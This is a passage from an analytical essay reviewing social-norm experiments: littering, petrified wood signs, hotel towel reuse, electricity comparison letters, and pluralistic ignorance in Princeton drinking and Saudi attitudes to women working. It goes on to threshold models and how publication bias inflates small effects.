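The researchers then left out the stranger and varied only the litter. They gave handbills to 358 visitors at an amusement park, just before a corner that led to a path with between 0 and 16 handbills already on it. On the clean path, 18% of visitors littered, compared with 10% when there was a single handbill and about 40% on the most littered paths. The drop from 18% to 10% was again not significant, so they tried a larger sample and a more noticeable piece of litter. They put flyers in the mailboxes of 484 students in a women's hall of residence. On a clean floor, 10.7%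 dropped the flyer, compared with 26.7% on a littered floor. When the only litter was a hollowed-out piece of watermelon rind, 3.6% did, significantly fewer than on the clean floor. The rind presumably made people notice how clean the rest of the floor was.

An accident gave Cialdini and colleagues a way to test norms about what people approve of. One windy day, the litter they had put in the car park blew into a neat line against a wall, as if someone had swept it, and almost nobody added to it. They later swept litter into piles themselves to signal that somebody disapproved of littering. After a stranger dropped a handbill, 18% of drivers littered when the litter was in piles, compared with 45% when it was scattered. When no stranger dropped anything, the figures were 29% and 33%. The researchers admitted that drivers might have littered less simply because they disliked a man who dropped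 paper beside neat piles. In three later experiments with 552 adults, the researchers drew attention to the norm in other ways and again found that people followed it only when they were thinking about it.

FORRT's *Social Norms* describes a 2021 replication that supports part of this. How much people littered again depended on how clean the place was, but even one piece of litter could lead them to drop more. The evidence that people litter where others have littered therefore looks solid, but the evidence that one conspicuous piece discourages them is weaker.

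### The petrified wood

If the theory is right, a warning that too many people do something could encourage others to do it. Petrified Forest National Park in Arizona used to warn visitors that thieves were taking 14 tons of fossil wood a year, mostly in small pieces. Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues tested such signs on 2,655 visitors over five weekends (*Managing social norms for persuasive impact*, 2006). They laid 20 pieces of wood along each of three paths, put a sign at the start and counted the missing pieces every two hours.

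Visitors took 7.9% of the pieces when the sign said that many past visitors had removed wood, and 5.0% when it said that the vast majority had left it alone. They took 5.3% when asked to leave the wood in the park and 1.7% when asked not to remove it.

This study can't show that such warnings backfire, though people often cite it as proof. Every path had a sign, so nobody knows how much wood visitors would have taken without one. The warning may have increased theft or merely failed to reduce it. The difference between the two signs about past visitors could also be due to chance (p = 0.166). Visitors took only 19 pieces in the worst condition and 5 in the best, and the statistical tests treated each piece as a separate event, although one family may have taken several.

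The two requests are also an odd test of injunctive norms, because they told visitors what to do without mentioning what other people approve of. The most effective sign showed a hand taking wood, with a red bar across it, and may have worked because it was a clear prohibition.

The park kept its old signs because visitors had told rangers in interviews that learning about the scale of the theft would make them less likely to steal. Cialdini and colleagues were disappointed, with some reason, since people are poor judges of what influences them. But the researchers' evidence against the signs was weaker than they suggested.

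### The hotel towels

Cialdini's example of a hotel sign that worked much better than the usual environmental appeals comes from two experiments. Goldstein, Cialdini and Griskevicius (2008), in *A Room with a Viewpoint*, put different signs in the bathrooms of a mid-priced hotel in the American Southwest. The standard sign asked guests to help save the environment by reusing their towels. The other added that almost 75% of guests did so when asked. Room attendants recorded whether each guest staying at least two nights reused a towel on the first possible day.

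Of 433 guests, 44.1% of those who saw the norm message reused a towel, compared with 35.1% of those who saw the standard one. With a sample of that size, the true gain could be anywhere from nothing to about 18 percentage points. In a second, larger experiment, four versions of the norm message averaged 44.5%, against 37.2% for the standard appeal. The best version, at 49.3%, referred to guests who had stayed in the same room. When the researchers asked 53 other people how important various identities were to them, being a guest in a particular room came last, far below being a citizen. This suggests that people follow others who have been in the same place even if they feel no particular loyalty to them.

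In *A Room with a Viewpoint Revisited*, Bohner and Schlüter (2014) repeated the comparison in two German hotels, with 724 observations in one and 204 in the other. The table shows the percentage of guests who reused a towel.

| Experiment | Standard appeal | All norm signs | Same-room signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstein and colleagues, first | 35.1 | 44.1 | not used |
| Goldstein and colleagues, second | 37.2 | 44.5 | 49.3 |
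| Bohner and Schlüter, first | 83.7 | 81.9 | 78.0 |
| Bohner and Schlüter, second | 93.3 | 76.5 | 82.0 |

Norm messages did no better than the standard appeal in the first German hotel and did worse in the second. The 93.3% comes from only 30 guests, so it is weak evidence that norm messages do harm. The same-room signs did significantly worse than the hotel-guest signs in the first hotel and somewhat better in the second.

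The Germans may have had little room to improve, and a message that 75% of guests reuse their towels may not impress people who mostly do so already. But when Bohner and Schlüter asked 64 local adults to guess the figure, the average answer was 46%, so 75% should have been encouraging. The researchers suggest that guests who care about the environment may respond to the environmental argument and pay less attention to what others do. That is plausible, but the hotels differed in too many ways for a comparison to test it.

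Bohner and Schlüter also review two other sets of results. At an American resort, with nearly 400 observations per condition, Schultz, Khazian and Zaleski found that a descriptive message helped only if it also mentioned other guests' approval. In Alpine resorts, Reese, Loew and Steffgen counted 1.05 towels per person per day with a same-room sign, 1.63 with a hotel-guest sign and 1.32 with the standard appeal. The same-room sign again did well, with the lowest count, but norm messages as a whole had no significant advantage.

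Scheibehenne, Jamil and Wagenmakers pooled seven studies in *Bayesian Evidence Synthesis Can Reconcile Seemingly Inconsistent Results* (2016). Most of the seven had found nothing significant on their own. Together they gave a Bayes factor of about 37, meaning that the data were 37 times likelier if norm messages have an effect than if they have none. Carlsson, Schimmack and colleagues (2017) objected that the analysis had treated all the guests as if they came from a single study. This can create an effect from nothing. Suppose that 80% of guests in one hotel and 40% in another reuse their towels whatever the sign. If three-quarters of the guests in the first hotel see the norm message, but only a quarter in the second do, and the hotels are equally large, the pooled rates are:

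$$\text{norm: } 0.75 \times 80 + 0.25 \times 40 = 70\% \qquad \text{standard: } 0.25 \times 80 + 0.75 \times 40 = 50\%$$

In the real data, this problem barely changed the estimated effect, roughly a rise from 50% to 56% either way, but it changed the strength of the evidence much more. When Carlsson and colleagues kept the studies separate, the Bayes factor fell to between 7 and 12. When they also allowed the effect to differ even slightly from hotel to hotel, the evidence became inconclusive. They found no sign of publication bias. *Fixed or Random* (2017), the original team's reply, proposed averaging over models with and without differences between hotels. The table's results vary so much that the assumption of the same effect everywhere seems hard to defend.

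A rise from 50% to 56% corresponds to an effect size of about d = 0.12. In *Hotels re-explored*, Ekelund and Bergquist (2023) quote a larger figure of 0.25 for descriptive norms overall, from a meta-analysis by Nisa and colleagues. They calculate 0.27 for the original same-room sign, which is more than twice as large. In their own preregistered experiment, they asked 2,004 Americans to imagine a hotel stay and found that a same-room message made no difference to whether participants intended to reuse towels. There is therefore little evidence that the same-room sign is especially effective. Norm messages probably get a few more guests in a hundred to reuse a towel in some hotels, and none in others.

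### The electricity letters

Studies of household electricity use have much larger samples. This research began with *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms* (2007), in which Schultz, Nolan and colleagues read the meters of 290 homes in San Marcos, California, and hung notes on the doors comparing each household's use with the neighbourhood average. On a random half of the notes, they also drew a smiling face for households below the average or a frowning one for those above it. The table shows electricity use in kilowatt-hours per day before the first note and in the week after it.

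| Households | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High users, comparison only | 21.47 | 20.25 | −1.22 |
| High users, comparison and frown | 20.63 | 18.91 | −1.72 |
| Low users, comparison only | 10.38 | 11.27 | +0.89 |
| Low users, comparison and smile | 10.34 | 10.58 | +0.24 |

Low users who saw only the comparison increased their use by about 9%, an effect Schultz and colleagues called the destructive power of norms. Across all the homes that got the comparison alone, the rises and falls almost cancelled out. Low users who also got a smiling face did not significantly increase their use.

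But high users tend to use less electricity later, and low users more, even if nobody sends them anything. A family that was on holiday for part of the first fortnight would count as a low user, then use more electricity once it was home. This is called regression to the mean. Every household in the San Marcos study got a note, so the study can't separate regression to the mean from the effect of the comparison. *The power of regression to the mean* (2015) reports two similar experiments on students' fruit and snack eating that included groups without a message. The norm messages had no effect beyond the changes seen in those groups. Eating habits may respond differently from electricity use, but the result makes the original boomerang effect much less convincing.

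The smiling face comparison is better evidence, because low users were randomly assigned to get a face or not, so regression to the mean should affect both groups equally. The groups' changes in electricity use differed by 0.65 kilowatt-hours in the first week, but the published standard errors imply a margin of error of about 0.9. Over the next three weeks the difference was 0.88, with a margin of about 0.85. The smile may well have helped, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests.

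A company called Opower turned the idea into regular letters that combined a household's own figures, a comparison with similar homes and a message of approval. Power companies usually sent them to a random half of their customers at first, which provided the missing control group. A 2018 sequel by Schultz, Nolan and colleagues, also called *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms*, reports average savings of 2% to 5% across more than 100 of these programmes. The best-known source, economist Hunt Allcott's 2011 analysis of the early trials, put the average at about 2%.

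For the San Marcos homes, 2% would be 0.3 kilowatt-hours a day. Homes there differed with a standard deviation of 7.1, so the effect size is:

$$d = \frac{0.3}{7.1} \approx 0.04$$

This effect is far below what psychologists call small, and a study of 290 homes would probably have missed it. But the letters have reached more than 60 million households, and Schultz and colleagues put the total saving at 11 billion kilowatt-hours over ten years, enough to supply a million American homes for one year. It is unclear how much of the saving is due to the comparison with neighbours, because people may also save when they see only their own energy use.

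In a large trial that Allcott and Todd Rogers reported in 2014, the savings halved after the letters stopped, but the households still used significantly less electricity than those that had never received letters.

### Averages across many trials

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* (Papakonstantinou, Flecke and colleagues, 2025) combined 89 studies of health behaviour, with 85,759 participants. Most of the messages they tested described what others do. The average effect was d = 0.14, but it fell to 0.01 after a correction for publication bias, which inflates averages because positive results are more likely to be published.

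They conclude that norm messages don't improve health behaviour. That seems slightly too strong, because the corrected estimate has a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.09, which includes an effect twice the size of the one I calculated for electricity.

The average also combines very different results. Letters comparing healthcare professionals' prescribing with that of others had an effect of 0.34 after two years, in a trial with about 5,000 participants. A message encouraging veterans to attend appointments had an effect of −0.01 among more than 9,000 participants. The most striking result (d = 0.99) came from a 15-month statewide campaign about drinking, while most of the other studies used a single message or letter. We can't tell from one campaign whether repetition was the reason, but the result is a reason not to treat one bathroom sign as a test of how much years among the same neighbours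 can influence people.

Norm messages may not change what people do as much as what they say they will do. Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared messages, delivery methods, behaviours and populations, but they did not compare self-reported outcomes with observed ones. The best available clue is a meta-analysis of 572 studies of environmental behaviour. Ekelund and Bergquist cite it as showing that descriptive norms are more closely related to intentions than to behaviour. If the same is true of norm messages, experiments that ask about intentions will tend to overstate how much the messages change behaviour.

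Field experiments are a minority in some parts of the literature. *Why should I when no one else does* reviews 54 studies of messages about sustainable behaviours that most people have not yet adopted, and only about a fifth of the studies were field experiments. Many of these messages describe the behaviour as becoming more common. Ekelund and Bergquist tested such a message on 2,540 British meat-eaters, telling some of them that more and more hotel guests were choosing a vegetarian breakfast. The message had no significant effect on their choice of breakfast, which was hypothetical.

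### What a reused towel says about its owner's values

A hotel guest who hangs up his towel after reading that most guests reuse theirs may have started to care more about saving water. He may have cared all along and only now learned what the hotel expects. Or he may have no view on the matter and hang up his towel out of habit.

The last possibility is common. The second German hotel had no towel programme before the study, yet 64.3% of guests left a used towel on the rack in the week before the signs went up. A towel on a rack is therefore poor evidence of a private value, with or without a sign. Even the additional guests who reuse towels after seeing a norm message may be people who find it almost no trouble.

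New information about what others do is a reasonable explanation for why some of the American guests responded to the 75% figure. It can't be the full explanation, because the figure should also have surprised many Germans, and they did not respond to it.

The littering experiments suggest another explanation. Drivers littered at very different rates depending on what they had noticed a minute earlier, and they are unlikely to have changed their opinion of litter between the lift and the car. More likely, they had several considerations in mind, such as tidiness, convenience and not standing out, and their surroundings affected which of these they acted on. If so, the values people act on can change considerably while their private values stay the same.

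Ekelund and Bergquist tested directly whether the norm message changed people's motives, by asking how obliged they felt to reuse their towels and how much they wanted to benefit others by doing so. On a seven-point scale, obligation averaged 4.59 after the norm message and 4.62 after the standard one, and the wish to benefit others averaged 5.46 and 5.39. In the breakfast experiment, both motives were stronger when the hotel claimed to have done something for the environment or its guests first, so the questions can detect a change. But the norm message hadn't changed people's intentions either, so the result doesn't show what happens to the motives of people who do respond to such a message.

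Existing values also seem to affect how people respond to the message. Schultz and colleagues describe Costa and Kahn's reanalysis of the electricity trials, which found that one group of households used more electricity after getting the letters. These were politically conservative households with above-average use that neither donated to environmental groups nor paid extra for renewable energy. They may have seen saving energy as something other kinds of people do. The finding needs replication because this narrow group was defined by several features at once.

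The electricity savings that lasted after the letters stopped are the most promising sign of a changed priority, but a household that had bought an efficient fridge or got used to switching off the lights would also keep saving, even if it cared no more about energy than before. Researchers could survey people's private values before and after the letters, and check whether the same households had also begun to save energy in ways the letters never mentioned, such as driving less.

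## When people misjudge what others think

People learn something new from a message about what most others do only if they had guessed wrong. In some groups, most members guess wrong in the same direction. Daniel Katz, a student of the psychologist Floyd Allport, found an early example among white fraternity members at Syracuse University. Most said privately that they did not object to admitting members of racial minorities, but they consistently voted against admitting them. They believed that most other members objected. Katz and Allport published the finding in 1931, in the book that introduced the term pluralistic ignorance.

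### How a group misreads itself

Miller (2023), in *A century of pluralistic ignorance*, gives the example of a lecturer who asks a confused class if there are any questions. Each student keeps quiet for fear of asking something stupid. He sees that no other hand is up and concludes that the others have understood, which makes asking seem even riskier. His silence then helps to convince his neighbours that they are the only ones who are lost. Each student knows that he is silent out of embarrassment, but mistakenly assumes that the others are silent because they have nothing to ask.

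The same loop can protect a moral norm. Someone privately doubts the norm but says nothing. His friends take his silence for agreement and hide their own doubts, and their silence confirms his impression that he is alone.

In larger groups, people can't see everyone, so they judge the group by the members they notice. Prison guards and inmates both tended to think their peers were more hostile to the other side than they themselves were, partly because hardliners were more likely to appoint themselves spokesmen. Such errors can make a group look either more conservative or more liberal than it is. A 1972 study at Vassar College, a liberal institution, found that students overestimated how liberal other students were, apparently because the most liberal students and teachers were also the most outspoken.

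Pluralistic ignorance, a shared error about what others think, is easy to confuse with the false-consensus effect, in which people overestimate how much others are like them. The two can occur together, as they did in Riyadh, where Bursztyn and colleagues asked each man how many of the 29 others in his session would agree that women should be allowed to work outside the home. Supporters guessed 18.7 on average and opponents guessed 13.4, so each side's guesses leaned towards its own view, as false consensus predicts. But both sides also showed pluralistic ignorance, because their guesses were far below the true number of about 25.

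### Drinking at Princeton

The best-known studies of pluralistic ignorance are the four that Prentice and Miller published in 1993. In one, Princeton students rated how comfortable they and the average student were with drinking on campus. On an 11-point scale, the students placed the average student almost two points above themselves. If the sample was representative, they can't all have been right, because students cannot on average be less comfortable than the average student. In a second study, students also thought their friends were more comfortable than they were themselves.

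The third study followed students over a semester and found the drift described earlier towards the supposed norm, but only among men. In the fourth, students who thought they differed more from the others also tended to feel more alienated from campus life, although the difference was largely imaginary.

The men's drift is the most important result for whether values are socially shaped, because it suggests that a norm few people privately hold can eventually create the support it was wrongly thought to have. But the study included only about fifty students and was not a randomised experiment. Prentice and Miller suggested that drinking mattered more to men's social standing, which would explain why the women did not change. With so few women in the study, however, a modest drift among them could easily have gone unnoticed.

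The basic misjudgement is much better established. The news report *Students overestimate alcohol abuse* describes surveys of more than 75,000 students at 130 colleges by the sociologist Wesley Perkins and his colleagues. Most students overestimated how much other students drank, in some cases by three or more drinks. These surveys concern what students do, while the Princeton questions were about how they feel, so the results show similar errors about different kinds of norm.

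Schroeder and Prentice tried to correct the error. New students at Princeton discussed either pluralistic ignorance or how to make decisions in a drinking situation. Four to six months later, those who had learned about pluralistic ignorance reported drinking less than the others. Both groups had discussed alcohol, so merely thinking about it can't explain the difference. The difference could partly come from what students were willing to report, because students who have learned that their peers are uneasy about drinking have less reason to boast about it.

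### What couples did after a correction

The study in Riyadh has a stronger design, because Bursztyn and colleagues looked for effects on job-seeking as well as on stated intentions. They held 17 sessions in a hotel, each with about 30 men from the same part of the city. On average, a man knew 15 of the other 29. The men answered on their phones, and every other chair faced backwards so they couldn't read each other's screens. Whoever guessed the others' answers most accurately won a $20 gift card. The average guess was 63%, and the true figure was 87%.

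To correct their guesses, a random half of the men saw a chart of the answers from their own session. The men then chose between signing their wives up for the job-matching service and taking a $5 gift card. Sign-ups rose mainly among men who had not overestimated the others' support, from 21% without the chart to 34% with it. Among men who had guessed too high, the rate was 31% without the chart and 28% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. This pattern suggests that the chart worked by changing beliefs about other men, although the difference in its effect between the two groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.115).

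Three to five months later, the researchers reached 381 of the men by phone.

| Husbands' answers at follow-up | Saw no chart | Saw the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Wife had applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Wife had interviewed for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Wife was employed outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| Would sign wife up for driving lessons | 65.3% | 76.4% |
| Average guess of neighbours' support for women working | 43.9% | 56.6% |

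All of these differences except the one in employment were statistically significant. Some are based on small numbers, such as the 11 wives against 2 in the interview figures. The difference in applications may also be partly due to the job service, which sent weekly emails listing vacancies to the wives whose husbands had signed them up. The answers about driving lessons and neighbours suggest that the chart had wider effects, but the driving question was hypothetical, and all the results rely on what husbands said.

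The last row of the table also shows that the correction had little lasting effect. Men who had seen that almost nine in ten of the others supported women working still guessed that barely more than half of their neighbours did. They may have forgotten the figure or thought that the men in the hotel were unusual.

The researchers then tested the same information on women. A survey company offered about 300 female job-seekers a one-day job, either telephoning people from home or interviewing them in shopping malls for 20% more pay. Some of the women first learned that 82% of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home. This raised the share who chose the malls from 18% to about 33%, and the share who turned up from 15% to about 26%. Although the job lasted only a day, the women were making a real decision about work.

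Most of the men already favoured women working, so the 65 opponents are the best place to look for a change in private values. The chart raised sign-ups among them from 11% to about 22%, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. Even if the effect is real, it could mean either that some of them changed their minds or that they cared more about their reputation than about their objection.

### Hundreds of perceptions

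In *Misperceptions About Others*, Bursztyn and Yang (2022) collected 434 perceptions from 81 papers, on subjects ranging from immigrants' characteristics to other people's politics. They counted a guess as correct if it fell within half a standard deviation of the truth. Even by this fairly generous rule, only a fifth of the perceptions were guessed correctly by more than half of the respondents.

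People also tended to err in the same direction. For almost half of the perceptions, people who erred in one direction outnumbered those who erred in the other by at least 2.5 to 1. In the United States, more than 11 people overestimated the number of immigrants for every one who underestimated it.

Errors were larger when people judged groups they did not belong to. People also tended to assume that members of their own group shared their views and that outsiders held opposite ones. The comparison between groups is based on only eight papers, five of them about American Democrats and Republicans, so it may reflect American party politics more than how people judge outsiders in general.

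The largest single survey of this kind concerns climate change. Andre, Boneva, Chopra and Falk (2024), in *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action*, reported the answers of almost 130,000 people in 125 countries. Of these, 69% said they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, but on average respondents thought that 43% of people in their country would. People therefore underestimated how many others say they would pay. The survey can't show whether they also underestimated how many would actually pay, since nobody had to hand over any money, and respondents who doubted that others would keep such promises might be right.

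Information usually corrects such errors at least partly. In Bursztyn and Yang's review, all but one of the treatments moved beliefs in the intended direction, and about 40% of those they could compare with the truth closed at least half of the gap. Behaviour was harder to change. They measured this with the persuasion rate, which is roughly the share of people who changed their behaviour among those who still had room to change:

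$$f = 100 \times \frac{y_T - y_C}{e_T - e_C} \times \frac{1}{1 - y_0}$$

Here *y* is the share who act in each group, treatment (T) and control (C), *e* is the share in each group who received the information, and *y*₀ is the share who would have acted without the information. In Riyadh, 32.0% of the men who saw the chart signed up, compared with 23.5% of the others. Everyone in the treatment group saw the chart and nobody in the control group did, so the persuasion rate is 8.5/0.765, or about 11%.

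About a third of the studies had rates above 10%, and most of those measured behaviour immediately after giving the information. Studies that waited often found little or no effect. The Saudi wives' job applications are an exception, with a rate of about 11% after several months by the same formula. The rate for their employment was only about 2%.

Very few studies measured the same people's behaviour both immediately and later, so there is little direct evidence that the effects fade. The studies that measured behaviour later were also more often about politics, where behaviour may be harder to change in the first place. Bursztyn and Yang suggest another possibility, that the corrected belief was never the main reason for the behaviour. For example, someone hostile to immigrants who learns that they commit fewer crimes than he thought may decide that his real objection is that they take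 people's jobs.

### Hiding a preference

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for when perceived social pressure leads people to publicly express a preference they don't hold. Preference falsification can occur without pluralistic ignorance, which is a mistaken belief about what others think. For example, a dictator's subjects may all applaud him while knowing that the others are pretending too.

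When people mistake public support for sincere support, a regime can look secure until shortly before it falls. Kuran used this in *Sparks and Prairie Fires* (1989) to explain why revolutions, such as Iran's in 1979, surprise even the people who take part. Each person weighs the danger of opposing the regime against the discomfort of pretending to support it. As more people protest, opposition becomes safer, and at some point they join in. Growing private discontent makes them willing to join a smaller protest, but nobody can see this until they do.

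Kuran later argued, in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), that misrepresenting preferences in public can eventually change private preferences too. If nobody voices the arguments against a practice, the next generation may never encounter them and may accept the practice sincerely. This is a plausible way for a pretended value to become sincere, but it is hard to test because the process would take decades and many other things would change in that time.

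The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) that people's public behaviour may reveal little about them. Suppose 100 people are standing in a square, and each will join a riot once a certain number of others, their threshold, have joined. One person has a threshold of 0, another of 1, another of 2, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window. The person with a threshold of 1 then joins in, which brings in the person with a threshold of 2, and the process continues until all 100 are rioting.

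If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, and everyone else stayed the same, the first person would still break a window, but nobody would follow because nobody would have a threshold of 1. The average threshold would rise from 49.50 to 49.51, and the riot would shrink from 100 people to one. A newspaper would describe a violent mob in the first case and a lone vandal in the second, although the two crowds are almost identical.

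The same reasoning applies if the people are deciding whether to criticise a norm rather than whether to riot. All 100 might privately reject the norm, but an observer who counted public critics could find either one or a hundred, as could a model that learned values from public statements. The example is deliberately fragile, because each person's decision depends on one particular predecessor. If several people had a threshold of 1, changing one of them would make no difference. But the example shows why a sudden change in the opinions a small group expresses publicly is poor evidence of a sudden change in its members' private values.

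Before a 2016 protest march in Hong Kong, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues told some students how many of their fellow students planned to take part (*Protests as Strategic Games*, 2019). Students who learned that turnout would be higher than they had thought became less likely to go, perhaps because they felt less needed. Correcting a misperception can therefore reduce public support for a cause as well as increase it.

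### Enforcing a norm one rejects

The mistake becomes harder to discover if people punish dissenters to hide their own doubts. In *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (2009), Robb Willer, Ko Kuwabara and Michael Macy tested whether people do this. In one experiment, participants tasted wines after hearing other people's ratings, which were designed to conflict with what they could taste. In another, they judged the quality of an academic text. Many went along with the group. Participants then evaluated a lone dissenter, and those who had conformed under pressure criticised the dissenter when others would see their evaluation.

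The researchers argue that people who have merely gone along with a norm worry about looking insincere, and that criticising a dissenter makes them look like true believers. A third experiment supported part of this explanation, since observers took enforcement as a sign of genuine support. If this happens outside the laboratory, even fierce defence of a norm is unreliable evidence that anyone privately believes in it. But participants had little at stake in their opinions of wine or academic prose. Someone who helps to punish a dissenter over a religious or political question may find it harder to keep seeing himself as a sceptic, and may come to believe in the norm to justify what he has done.

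### Tight and loose cultures

Most earlier models of pluralistic ignorance assume that private attitudes stay fixed while public behaviour changes. *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance* (Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand, 2026) lets both change, along with people's beliefs about each other. It also compares tight cultures, which have strict norms and punish deviance, with loose ones, which are more tolerant.

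In their model, each person supports a new norm (*x* = 1), supports the old one (*x* = −1) or stays silent (*x* = 0), and chooses whichever gives the highest value of:

$$u = bx - c|x| + k_1 yx + k_2 \tilde{y}x$$

The new norm brings a benefit *b*, and taking either side costs *c*. The person's private attitude is *y*, and her estimate of the average attitude is *ỹ*. Both range from −1 (the old norm) to 1 (the new norm). The weights *k*₁ and *k*₂ measure how much she cares about being true to herself and about fitting in.

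Suppose *b* and *c* are both 0.2, and staying silent is worth 0. A woman moderately favours the new norm (*y* = 0.5) but thinks others oppose it (*ỹ* = −0.6). In a loose culture, with illustrative weights of 0.8 on her own view and 0.3 on other people's, supporting the new norm is worth 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.4 − 0.18 = 0.22, so she speaks up. In a tight culture, with the weights reversed, supporting the new norm is worth −0.33 and supporting the old one −0.07, so she stays silent. If she thought others opposed the new norm more strongly (*ỹ* = −0.9), supporting the old norm would be worth 0.17, and she would support it publicly even though she still favoured the new one.

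In the simulations, people adjust their attitudes and their beliefs about others after each round. Attitudes respond more readily to the new norm's benefits, at least in loose cultures. Beliefs about others depend partly on visible behaviour, which changes little until enough people have switched. So a gap can open between what people think and what others believe they think, even if everyone speaks honestly. The gap was large but brief in loose cultures, and it was smaller but lasted longer in tight ones. It eventually closed in both, unless people could see only those near them in a social network.

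The model is useful for interpreting surveys because it shows that a wide gap may mean attitudes are changing quickly rather than that people are afraid to speak. It is much less useful for explaining particular countries. Gavrilets and colleagues chose how tightness affects the weights on theoretical grounds rather than estimating it from data. They also say that 500 rounds could represent a couple of months or several decades, depending on the subject. They cite a study of 55 countries that found more pluralistic ignorance about climate change in looser ones, and suggest that researchers may have surveyed those countries when it was near its peak. But the model could explain the opposite result just as easily, by assuming that the surveys took place later.

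Gavrilets and colleagues recommend making it safer to speak out in tight cultures, for example through anonymity or legal protection. In loose cultures, they recommend promoting the new norm's benefits and using accurate polls. If Saudi Arabia counts as tight, the experiment in Riyadh suggests that accurate polls can help in tight cultures too.

### Are people really so wrong?

People who don't know the answer to a question about percentages often say something near the middle. This alone could make a group look mistaken about itself. Suppose the men in Riyadh had only a vague idea of what the others thought, and their guesses gave a weight of 35% to the truth and 65% to the middle of the scale:

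$$0.35 \times 87 + 0.65 \times 50 \approx 63$$

That is exactly the average guess. On this explanation, the men would have overestimated support for an unpopular view just as readily, so they had no particular illusion that their neighbours were conservative. A 60-country survey found a similar pattern, in which people underestimated approval of affirmative action where most people approved of it and overestimated it where most did not. Gavrilets and colleagues, who cite the survey, interpret this as a sign of countries near a tipping point, but guesses that drift towards the middle would produce the same pattern.

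Bursztyn and Yang looked for this problem across their collection. If people were just guessing near the middle, they should be right more often when the truth was also near the middle, but there was no clear sign of this. The errors were also about equally lopsided whether the truth was near the middle or at an extreme. These checks are reasonable, but they pool very different questions and could miss the problem in some of them. Individual results provide better evidence. The average guess in the climate survey was 43%, and the Saudi men who had seen no chart later guessed that 44% of their neighbours supported women working. A pull towards 50% can't move a guess from well above 50% to below it, so at least some people must have held a mistaken belief.

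Bursztyn and Yang found that errors were no less common in studies that paid for good guesses, which suggests that carelessness is not the main cause. But people who are paid may still not know what their neighbours think, and someone who has no idea may do best by naming a moderate figure, so rewards may not remove errors that come from guessing.

Miller defines pluralistic ignorance as being confidently mistaken, not just unsure. In Riyadh, the more confident men guessed more accurately, so many of the worst errors came from men who knew they were guessing. The success of the correction doesn't show whether the men had been confidently wrong or unsure, because the chart would have been just as informative to a man who had no idea what the others thought as to one who was sure they disapproved. Still, doubt may be enough to keep a husband quiet when speaking up could risk his reputation.

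The benchmark that researchers compare people's guesses with may also be wrong. It usually comes from people's own answers, and if respondents shade those answers to look good, their guesses about others may be more accurate than what they say about themselves. Bursztyn and Yang mention a study of social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic in which this was a problem. It is a particular concern in studies of drinking, because many people like to think of themselves as more sensible than average.

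In Saudi Arabia, the list method, which hides each man's answer about women working, found almost the same level of support as the direct question. Bursztyn and colleagues also asked some men to guess what others privately thought, instead of how they would answer, and got very similar guesses. So the men's guesses about others' answers were not simply allowing for dishonesty. List estimates are imprecise, and this one can't rule out that a few men in every hundred misreported their views. But misreporting is much less likely to explain the gap of about 25 percentage points between reported and guessed support.

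Even honest survey answers may not address the question people have in mind when they think about their neighbours. The different answers about family life in *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* point to one such gap. Most men in Riyadh may support women's freedom to work and still disapprove of a neighbour whose wife leaves small children to do so. A husband who expects disapproval could then be right about his neighbours even if he misjudges the survey results.

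## What replication failures and publication bias take away

Surveys can mislead because people may not answer candidly about themselves. Published experiments can also mislead, because researchers tend to write up statistically significant results and journals tend to accept them, while many null results go unpublished. This publication bias makes small effects look bigger than they are, and the effects of telling people about norms are mostly small.

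### How selection inflates an effect

Suppose a norm message really has an effect of d = 0.2. Many teams test it, each with 50 people who see the message and 50 who don't. Chance moves each team's estimate up or down, with a standard error (the typical size of that movement) of about:

$$SE \approx \sqrt{\frac{1}{50} + \frac{1}{50}} = 0.2$$

A positive estimate is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors above zero, or 0.39 here. That is almost twice the true effect, so a team needs luck to get there. About 17% of teams will, or one in six. If only those teams publish, the average published effect is:

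$$0.2 + 0.2 \times \frac{\varphi(0.96)}{1 - \Phi(0.96)} \approx 0.5$$

The 0.96 is the distance, in standard errors, from the true effect to the threshold, φ is the height of the bell curve at that point, and Φ is the area to its left. The published effect is two and a half times the real one, even though nobody in this example cheated or ran a bad experiment.

If the message had no effect, one team in forty would still get a significant positive result, and those results would average 0.47. Someone who read only the journals could barely tell a small effect from no effect.

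Publishing only significant results distorts the average much less when samples or effects are large. With 1,000 people per group, nearly every team would find the effect of 0.2, and the published average would be about right. In the line experiments, the effect is large. If the true effect is the 0.92 that Bond and Smith found, publishing only significant results would raise the average only to 1.02, even with 20 people per group. Publication bias is therefore a poor explanation for Asch's result, and the two recent replications in FORRT's atlas entry on Asch also support this conclusion.

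### Why the corrections disagree

Analysts who try to correct for publication bias have to guess what unpublished studies found. In one approach, the selection model, they check for a shortage of results that just miss statistical significance, estimate how much more likely significant results were to be published, and give extra weight to the kinds of results that seem to be missing.

Another approach uses the fact that small studies need larger estimates to reach significance. If the small studies in a literature report bigger effects than the large ones, selection may be part of the reason. The precision-effect test, or PET, fits a straight line to the published effects plotted against their standard errors, then uses the line to estimate the effect in a hypothetical study with a standard error of zero. A variant, PEESE, uses the squared standard error instead.

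These methods can disagree even in a simple example. If a literature consists of the 50-per-group studies above, which average 0.50 in print, and the 1,000-per-group studies, which average 0.20, PET estimates an effect of about 0.12 at zero standard error and PEESE estimates about 0.19. The true effect is 0.2, so PET has removed a good part of it. PET also overcorrects when small studies have larger effects for a legitimate reason, such as researchers talking to participants face to face. A selection model does well here if publication depended on the threshold, but badly if researchers dropped studies on some other basis.

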